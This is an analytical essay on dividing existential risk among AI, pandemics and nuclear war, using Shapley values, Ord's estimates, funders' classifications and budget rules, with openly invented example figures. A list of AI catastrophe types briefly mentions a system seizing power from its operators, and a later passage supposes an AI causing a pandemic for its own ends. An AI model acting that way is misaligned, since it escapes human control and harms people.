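Nuclear war: (0.60 + 0.59 + 0.60 + 0.94 + 0.91 + 0.91) ÷ 6 = 0.76 points

These add up to 9.73. As shares of the total, they are about 68%, 25% and 8%, with a small rounding difference.

The result is easier to interpret if we split the total into the risk each cause would produce alone and the change from combining them. AI alone would produce a risk of 6%, pandemics alone 2% and nuclear war alone 0.6%. AI and pandemics together produce 8.82%, which is 0.82 points more than the sum of their separate risks. AI's net effect on pandemic risk adds one point, and futures in which both hazards would have struck subtract 0.18. For AI and nuclear war, the extra risk is 0.34 points. The two remaining combinations, pandemics with nuclear war and all three together, subtract a total of 0.03 points.

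The Shapley value divides each of these amounts equally among the causes involved. AI gets its own 6 points, half of the 0.82, half of the 0.34, and about a hundredth of a point less for the combination of all three:

6 + 0.41 + 0.17 − 0.01 = 6.57 points

Instead of dividing each shared amount equally, an analyst could divide it in proportion to the risk that each cause would produce alone. AI alone would produce three times as much risk as pandemics alone, so it would get three quarters of the 0.82 points they share. AI's total would then be 6.91 points, with 2.19 for pandemics and 0.63 for nuclear war. These also add up to 9.73, and the example gives no reason to call either division the correct one.

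People who prefer the Shapley value usually defend it by citing the conditions it meets. As Sempere explains, the shares add up to the total, causes with identical effects get identical shares, and a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing. Shapley's theorem also requires that the shares of a combined total equal the sum of the shares of its parts. Only the Shapley value meets all four conditions. The proportional division fails the last one because dividing the risk as a whole can give different results from dividing it in parts.

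The Shapley value can also divide credit when removing any one person would not have changed the outcome. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so removing either man would not have prevented the invention, and each has a contribution of zero. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. In Sempere's hypothetical AI example, ten people independently reproduce OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and publish their copies, and the first publication does all the damage. Each person could truthfully say that the damage would have happened without them, but the Shapley value gives each a tenth of the blame.

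### Why the shares depend on the list

A serious weakness of the Shapley value is that, when a catastrophe requires several conditions at once, AI's share of the risk depends on how many of them the analyst lists. Suppose that a terrorist attack needs both an AI model's help and a way to make a virus. Removing either would prevent the attack, so each gets half of the risk. If the analyst then adds a third requirement, a DNA supplier that doesn't check its orders, AI's share falls from a half to a third, although nothing about AI or the attack has changed.

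In the invented example, misuse of AI adds 1.5 points to pandemic risk. Ignoring competing hazards, AI would get 0.75 of those points if AI and biotechnology were the only causes listed. If every such attack also needed an unchecked DNA order, listing that condition would reduce AI's share to 0.5 points. Adding the attacker's motive, the failure of the police to notice, and the lack of a vaccine would each shrink the share further. Removing AI's help would still prevent all of these attacks, so its contribution to them would remain 1.5 points.

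Sempere acknowledges this problem. In one of his examples, saving a life requires a charity, a charity evaluator, someone to make the charity famous and a donor. The donor gets credit for a quarter of a life, but would get only a hundredth if 100 participants were necessary. Counting one organization as several necessary participants also reduces the credit each of the others gets. In the vaccination-reminder example, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary.

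Longer lists don't always change the result so much. If the invented example lists AI twice, once for loss of control and once for its effects on the other hazards, the two entries together get 6.56 points instead of 6.57. The total barely changes because neither entry needs the other to cause harm. The problem arises when someone adds another condition that the same catastrophe requires, and every engineered pandemic requires many conditions.

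The Shapley value therefore suits a short list of contributors that everyone has agreed on in advance. Two reports with different lists could give AI very different shares even if they used the same facts.

### The debate over Shapley values

Most arguments about Shapley values in effective altruism concern credit among people. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a forum post, calls them the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. Another post, *Shapley values an introductory example*, says more cautiously that they have some attractive properties, but that no way of assigning credit is mathematically correct.

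Sempere's case for Shapley values begins with an example in which Alice and Bob can either jointly fund a project worth 15 units of benefit or each fund a separate project worth 10. If both join the larger project, each can claim that all 15 units depended on them, which looks better than 10. But separate projects would produce 20 units altogether. Shapley values credit each of them with only 7.5 units for the joint project, so both choose the separate ones.

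Critics on the EA Forum replied that the same calculation can lead to bad decisions. If Bob has already paid for the joint project, Alice can either complete it and add 15 units or fund her own project and add 10. Under a simple Shapley calculation, she still gets only 7.5 units of credit for completing the joint project, so her own project looks better even though it adds less. One commenter traced the objection to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued against judging an action by a person's share of the total benefit.

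Another critic imagines two uses of $5,000. The first would save three lives, but another donor is 99.9% certain to fund it anyway. The second would save one life and has no other donor. A simple Shapley calculation credits each possible donor with half of the three lives, so it favors the first use by 1.5 lives to one, even though the money would almost certainly do more good in the second.

Defenders of the Shapley value answered that these examples misuse it. Bob's payment is fixed, they argued, so it should be treated as part of the background. Alice is then the only participant and gets credit for all 15 units, so her Shapley value equals her ordinary contribution. Others doubted that many decisions are fixed, because large funders make similar choices year after year and other donors adjust their spending in response.

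This exchange narrows the disagreement considerably. Both sides use the ordinary contribution when everyone else's actions are settled, but they differ over how often that is the case and whether donors who influence each other should use Shapley values or try to act as a single group.

The strongest argument for Shapley values is much weaker when the causes are hazards instead of people. Alice and Bob may change their behavior depending on how they expect credit to be divided, but dividing the 9.73% differently won't make AI, pandemics and nuclear war cooperate. The people who work on those hazards do respond to credit, so Shapley values may still help them divide recognition for a joint project. That calculation would have to list people and organizations instead of hazards.

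### Treating existential risk as one category

Another option is not to divide the total. On this view, existential risk is a single category, because what matters is whether humanity keeps its potential, regardless of which hazard would have destroyed it. Suppose a nuclear war causes civilization to collapse, and an engineered virus later kills the scattered groups of survivors. Hospitals and vaccine factories would have contained the virus if the war hadn't happened, and the survivors would have rebuilt if the virus hadn't killed them.

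Suppose that this sequence has a 0.2% chance and that terrorists could not have made the virus without AI. Removing the war, the virus or AI would each lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points, so their contributions add up to 0.6 points. If the causes are removed in a fixed order, the first gets all 0.2 points and the others get none. The Shapley value gives each about 0.07 points. The rule for mixed cases counts the catastrophe under pandemics, because the virus made recovery impossible, and classes AI's part as amplification. Someone who treats existential risk as one category would record a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe and see no point in dividing it among the causes.

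Such cases belong to a wider group called combination existential risks, an idea that the EA Forum entry on compound risks credits Ozy Brennan with introducing in 2019. The entry notes that none of the events involved has to be an existential risk on its own, and gives the example of climate change raising international tension, which sets off a race to build AI. These dangers can't be left to separate specialists, although a list of hazards can suggest that they can.

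Leaving the total undivided also fits the remedy Elga and colleagues suggest for people's poor choices. They would show decision-makers complete spending plans, each labeled with its effect on overall existential risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one by one. Decision-makers could then compare two plans without assigning the AI-assisted virus to a category.

But somebody still has to estimate the effect of each plan, which requires knowledge of particular hazards. A virologist can judge how far a new vaccine would reduce pandemic risk, but has no special insight into whether an AI system will escape control. The total also doesn't show how much of the risk comes from each hazard. A risk of 9.73% could come almost entirely from AI or almost entirely from pandemics, and the two cases would need very different precautions.

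Someone who refuses to divide the total can still ask how much AI adds to it, and only has to give up the claim that the added risk belongs to AI alone. Even if existential risk is one category, AI's contribution in the example is still 7.14 points, because that figure compares total risk in two worlds.

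## Using the result to compare causes

People who compare causes usually start from published estimates, which rarely come with an explanation of where AI's effect on other hazards is counted. Two figures for "the risk from AI" can differ by several percentage points just because one includes AI-assisted pandemics, while in the other they are counted as a biological risk.

### What published figures include

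Ord's 1 in 10 for "unaligned AI" is a well-known example. MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists five kinds of AI catastrophe that the figure might cover:

1. A system doesn't try to do what its operators want, and perhaps seizes power.
2. A system tries to do what they want but makes a catastrophic mistake.
3. A system serves its operators faithfully, and they use it against everyone else.
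4. A system serves what humanity believes it values, which turns out to be the wrong thing.
5. A system destabilizes something else, such as nuclear strategy, as a by-product of its work.

Ord writes mostly about the first kind, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a future that AI controls. MichaelA sees three possible readings of the 1 in 10. It could cover all five kinds, only some of them because Ord thinks the rest are negligible, or only some of them while the rest are substantial but have no estimate of their own. MichaelA tentatively thinks that at least the first four kinds matter and that none outweighs the other three combined, so either narrower reading would be a reason to worry more than 1 in 10 suggests.

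The rest of Ord's table allows a rough check on the third reading. He gave 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and for unforeseen dangers of human origin, 1 in 50 for a group that includes dystopias and nanotechnology, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. If these risks and the 1 in 10 for AI are independent, they combine to nearly 18%, slightly more than his total of 1 in 6. That leaves no room for a large category of AI risk outside the table. If Ord considered misuse a serious danger, he presumably counted it somewhere in the table, perhaps under pandemics or dystopias. But he rounded his figures heavily, so this check is weak.

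Ord later explained that his estimates for hazards such as nuclear war and supervolcanoes include some indirect effects. He assumed that a collapse of civilization was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, but that humanity would recover from nine collapses in ten. A collapse without recovery was therefore about as likely as direct extinction, so including it roughly doubled his estimates. He did not include the hazards' roles as risk factors, such as the harm from living on the brink of a nuclear war that never happens.

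His nuclear figure therefore suits an exclusive list. He doesn't mention AI in his comment, but if he treated it the same way, his 1 in 10 for AI leaves out AI's effect on pandemics. His 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics should already include that effect, because it is an estimate for the actual future.

The 1 in 10 for AI leaves out amplification, and it is better to record that effect next to the figures for AI and pandemics than to change either figure. Suppose a reader thinks that half of the risk from engineered pandemics, or 1.67 points, depends on AI. If they add this to AI's 10 points and leave pandemics at 3.33, the two figures add up to 15 points instead of 13.33, even though the total risk hasn't changed. Subtracting the 1.67 points from pandemics would correct the sum, but biosecurity analysts would then see a figure half as large as the danger they face.

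### One row per catastrophe, and a column for AI

This can be done in five steps:

1. Make one row for each kind of catastrophe, and apply the same rule to every mixed case.
2. Enter each risk as things are heading, and check that the rows add up to total existential risk.
3. Enter each risk in the comparison world.
4. Subtract the second figure from the first to find AI's effect on that row.
5. Never add a figure for AI's effect to a figure for risk.

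Here is the table for the invented example, with a world without further AI as the comparison:

| Catastrophe | Risk as things are heading | Risk without further AI | AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct AI catastrophe | 6% | 0% | 6 points |
| Pandemic | 3% | 2% | 1 point |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.6% | 0.4 points |
| Correction for futures with more than one hazard | −0.27% | −0.01% | −0.26 points |
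| Total | 9.73% | 2.59% | 7.14 points |

Adding down a column is always safe, but adding across a row counts AI's effect twice. If pandemic risk is 3% and AI accounts for one percentage point of that, the total is still 3%, not 4%.

The table also shows why people who agree on the facts can disagree about the size of "the risk from AI". The risk is 6 points if the phrase means direct risk and 7.14 points if it means AI's whole contribution. The figure for pandemics is 3% either way.

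Other risk factors can have their own columns. A column for great-power war would show how much of the risk in each row depends on the threat of such a war. These columns also overlap, since some wars would happen only because of AI, so adding them together would count some of the risk twice.

### How two organizations classify the work

80,000 Hours lists AI-enabled biological weapons in two places. In early 2026, it warned in its entry on pandemics that AI may make such weapons easier to create, and it had a separate entry on malicious actors who use AI to create catastrophic weapons. The site's menu puts "Engineered pandemics" among the core problems and "Catastrophic AI misuse" among the emerging priorities. *Catastrophic AI misuse* calls bioweapons the new destructive technology of most concern, and one of its remedies, screening orders for synthetic DNA, is ordinary biosecurity work.

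80,000 Hours lists AI alongside other problems, though it thinks AI might affect all of them. This is harmless in a career guide, where a reader only needs to find a useful job, but it becomes a problem if someone treats the entries as separate amounts of risk. Because AI might affect every other problem on the list, it fits well as a column in a table of those problems.

The June 2025 revision of the list shows how hard it is to keep the two apart. 80,000 Hours merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025), which removed one overlap, but the merged entry still overlaps with those on AI and pandemics. The revision also added AI-enabled power grabs, with the caveat that they might not be a big additional problem if people dealt adequately with the others. It dropped three "meta" problems, including better decision-making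 by institutions, because they were hard to rank against specific problems and repeated material elsewhere. Better institutions would lower the risk in many rows at once, so they are a security factor and have no row of their own.

Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, keeps separate budgets for AI and biosecurity. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments in 2025 of $351 million for AI safety, security and the growth of that field, and $65 million for biosecurity. For 2026, Coefficient Giving expected more than $1 billion for the AI work and had already committed over $150 million for biosecurity.

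Some of the money budgeted for biosecurity goes toward preventing AI catastrophes. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in May 2026, invited biosecurity applications for respirators and air filters, but also for classifiers that detect attempts to misuse AI models and for tests of whether models can help experts make novel pathogens. In announcing the call, Coefficient Giving also mentioned AI systems that might themselves use biotechnology in harmful ways. If such a system caused a pandemic for its own ends, the pandemic would count as direct AI risk under the rule for mixed cases.

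Elsewhere, similar work is funded as AI safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that the forum, an industry body, supported the Virology Capabilities Test through the AI Safety Fund. A funder's label therefore shows which staff handle a project but is a poor guide to which risk the project reduces.

### A project that screens models for biological misuse

Suppose a funder with an AI program and a biosecurity program is considering a $10 million project. The project would check AI models for biological knowledge that could help an attacker, and build filters that block dangerous requests. In the invented example, misuse of AI adds 1.5 points to pandemic risk. Suppose the project would remove 0.2 of them, which lowers pandemic risk from 3% to 2.8%. Allowing for the other two hazards, as before, the fall in total risk is:

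0.2 points × 0.94 × 0.99 = 0.19 points

The project is worth 0.19 points of total existential risk, whichever program pays for it.

The project lowers the contributions of AI and pandemics by 0.19 points each, so both programs can truthfully report that it reduced their problem. A director who adds the two reports together will think the project achieved twice as much as it did.

Sharing the cost can make this worse. The project removes about 0.02 points per million dollars, but if each program pays $5 million and claims the whole benefit, each will report about 0.04. The project would then look better than a single-program project that removes 0.03. To avoid this, the funder can enter the project once, with its full cost and its full effect on total risk. If the programs want to divide the credit afterward, they can use Shapley values or any other rule whose shares add up to 0.19 points.

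The 0.2 points should also be a net figure. It should leave out attackers who would switch to a model without filters, and subtract any protection lost because the filters block vaccine researchers.

### Dividing a budget in proportion to risk

In *The Precipice*, Ord says that the world's resources should go to each risk in proportion to its contribution to total risk when the risks are equally tractable, or when nobody knows which is more tractable. He credits this rule to Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

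Whether the rule is right depends on how fast returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* refers to an argument that the expected benefit of work on a problem of unknown difficulty often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same benefit. This makes sense if the solution is as likely to cost between $1 million and $2 million as between $2 million and $4 million, and so on.

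If spending x dollars on a risk of size c has a benefit of c × log(x), the value of the next dollar is proportional to c ÷ x. When the money is divided in the best way, the next dollar is worth the same for every risk, since otherwise moving money between risks would help. So c ÷ x must be the same for every risk, which means that spending is proportional to the size of the risk, as Ord's rule requires.

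The rule changes under other assumptions. If the benefit grows with the square root of spending, the value of the next dollar is proportional to c ÷ √x, and the best x is proportional to c². A risk twice as large should then get four times as much money.

Equal tractability is also a strong assumption. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives an example in which two people agree that one cause is 300 times larger in scale than another. One of them says the larger cause might be 100 times less tractable, so the smaller one should get a third as much money. According to the post, this is a very strong claim, because that person must think that the smaller cause is unusually tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the larger one.

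That is a good reply when the scales differ by a factor of 300. For AI and pandemics, the factor is only two in the invented example and three in Ord's table, so a much smaller difference in tractability could reverse the order. Critics of Ord's chapter on comparing risks think there may be such a difference. They argue that scientists understand pandemics fairly well and that most of the remaining obstacles are in engineering and policy, while experts still disagree about how an AI catastrophe would happen. With logarithmic returns, x is proportional to size times tractability. If pandemics were three times as tractable as direct AI risk, the example's ratio of 6 to 3 in favor of AI would become 9 to 6 in favor of pandemics.

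Even with equal tractability, the rule fails if someone uses overlapping contributions as budget shares. In the example, AI contributes 73% of total risk, pandemics 29% and nuclear war 9%, so a budget of $100 million would need $111 million. Scaling the shares down to 100% hides the mistake without correcting it:

| Cause | From the rows of the table | From the contributions, scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|
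| AI | $60 million | $66 million |
| Pandemics | $30 million | $26 million |
| Nuclear war | $10 million | $8 million |

AI gains $6 million in the second version because its share includes risk that the rows assign to pandemics and nuclear war. Those causes lose money because scaling shrinks every share, even though their own contributions include the same risk. Dividing by rows is the better starting point, as long as the $30 million for pandemics can fund any work that prevents them, including screening AI models.

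Ord's rule describes how the whole world should divide its resources, and a single funder should move the world closer to that division. 80,000 Hours calls this the "world portfolio" and estimates that preventing engineered pandemics gets $1–2 billion a year. If the example's invented risks were correct, direct AI risk should then get $2–4 billion. A funder might reasonably spend almost everything on AI if others were neglecting it. So although Coefficient Giving committed more than five times as much to AI as to biosecurity in 2025, it doesn't necessarily think AI is five times as dangerous.

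Ord's critics also object that he never explains how to combine his various ways of judging a risk. He considers scale, tractability and neglectedness; how a disaster would start, spread and finish humanity off; how risks are correlated; whether something is a risk factor; and whether a danger is soon, sudden or sharp (meaning that it comes without smaller disasters as a warning). The critics argue that people can therefore choose the framework that supports the answer they already preferred. In their example, one person favors AI because it has the highest probability and may give no warning, while another favors nuclear war because it could happen sooner and makes other disasters more likely.

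The table settles part of this dispute. It expresses the claim that nuclear war makes other disasters more likely as a number of points in each row, which can be compared with AI's effect on the same rows. How soon a danger could arrive and whether it would give warning affect when to spend money and what another year of work would achieve, so these factors belong in the estimate for each project. Adding them to the scale as a bonus would be arbitrary.

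### When the cheapest remedy has nothing to do with AI

Even when AI adds a lot to a risk, work outside AI may be the best way to reduce it. A respirator, for example, works as well against a virus made with a chatbot's help as against any other. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity program funds both stockpiles of protective equipment and safeguards on AI models.

Suppose that another $10 million would buy enough equipment to cut the risk of every kind of existential pandemic by a fifth. This figure is invented too, and it flatters the equipment in order to make the comparison clear:

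| Use of $10 million | Pandemic risk falls to | Total risk falls by | AI's contribution falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening AI models | 2.8% | 0.19 points | 0.19 points |
| Protective equipment | 2.4% | 0.56 points | 0.16 points |

The equipment removes about three times as much risk as the screening. It also does more against misuse of AI, removing a fifth of the 1.5 points that misuse adds, or 0.3 points, compared with 0.2 for the screening. Yet AI's contribution falls slightly less with the equipment, because the equipment would also make the world without further AI safer, and the contribution is the difference between the two worlds. A funder aiming to reduce AI's contribution would therefore choose the screening, even though it removes less risk.

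Real projects might rank in the opposite order, because screening can also stop some misuse unrelated to biology, and respirators help only if people have them and wear them in time. Once the equipment is in place, screening removes only 0.15 points, because the equipment would already have contained some of the attacks that screening stops.

The same reasoning applies to nuclear war. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* suggests that countries move away from launch-on-warning, a policy of firing missiles before an apparent attack has landed. This would give leaders more time to discover that an AI system had raised a false alarm, without requiring changes to any AI system. For pandemics, the essay recommends limits on using AI in research that could also help attackers, and stronger international rules on biological weapons. It argues that Open Philanthropy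 was best placed to work on such problems because it already made grants in both AI and biosecurity.

Ord's critics go further and favor general resilience, such as secure supplies of food, water and medicine, partly because they distrust all estimates of unprecedented risks. Resilience can help against dangers that nobody has foreseen, and funders can support it without knowing how much of the danger comes from AI. But a funder with limited money still has to judge whether a food stockpile would do more good than a vaccine laboratory, which requires at least a rough estimate of the risks each would reduce.

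### Ord's warning about risk factors

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the idea of risk factors was "a dangerous observation" because it could draw people into broad, popular work. But he thought that people who ignored it would be too insular, each working on one hazard in isolation. He and Wiblin discussed several ways the idea could go wrong. The factor may be small, it may be large but affected by so many things that one person's work hardly matters, or there may be no targeted way to work on it. Arden Koehler, who interviewed him with Wiblin, suggested that people might use the idea to justify what they had wanted to do anyway, and Ord agreed that he had this kind of thing in mind.

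If returns are logarithmic, crowding can matter a lot. Suppose that doubling the world's spending on either education or engineered pandemics would remove one point of existential risk, and that the world spends $5 trillion a year on education and $1.5 billion on engineered pandemics. Another $10 million would then remove about 0.01 points if spent on pandemics and about 0.000003 points if spent on education. The money would do more than 3,000 times as much good in the neglected area, even though the two problems are assumed to have the same scale.

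The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Someone who runs a retraining program for workers who lose their jobs to AI could argue that the program lowers existential risk by preventing unrest. But to compare it with other programs, its supporters would have to estimate which row it lowers, by how many points, and at what cost.

### Errors and how to spot them

A reader can spot many errors in comparing causes without knowing anything about viruses or missiles, but an estimate with no visible errors may still rest on poor guesses.

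| Error | How it shows in an estimate |
|---|---|
| Adding amplification to the figure for AI and leaving the other figures unchanged | The total goes up although no hazard has become more dangerous. |
| Treating every catastrophe that involves AI as one that AI caused | The figure grows as more people use AI, and there is no estimate for a world without it. |
| Leaving out the comparison world | Readers can't tell whether "the risk AI adds" is relative to no AI, slower AI or better rules. |
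| Comparing different periods or different disasters | One figure covers a year and another a century, or one counts epidemics and another counts extinction. |
| Mixing gross and net effects | A safeguard appears to prevent more harm than AI does. |
| Using overlapping contributions as budget shares | The shares add up to more than 100%, or somebody has scaled them down to fit. |
| Letting two programs claim the same project | The reductions they report add up to far more than the fall in total risk. |
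| Treating the size of a risk as the value of working on it | The recommendation names a cause but no project and no cost. |
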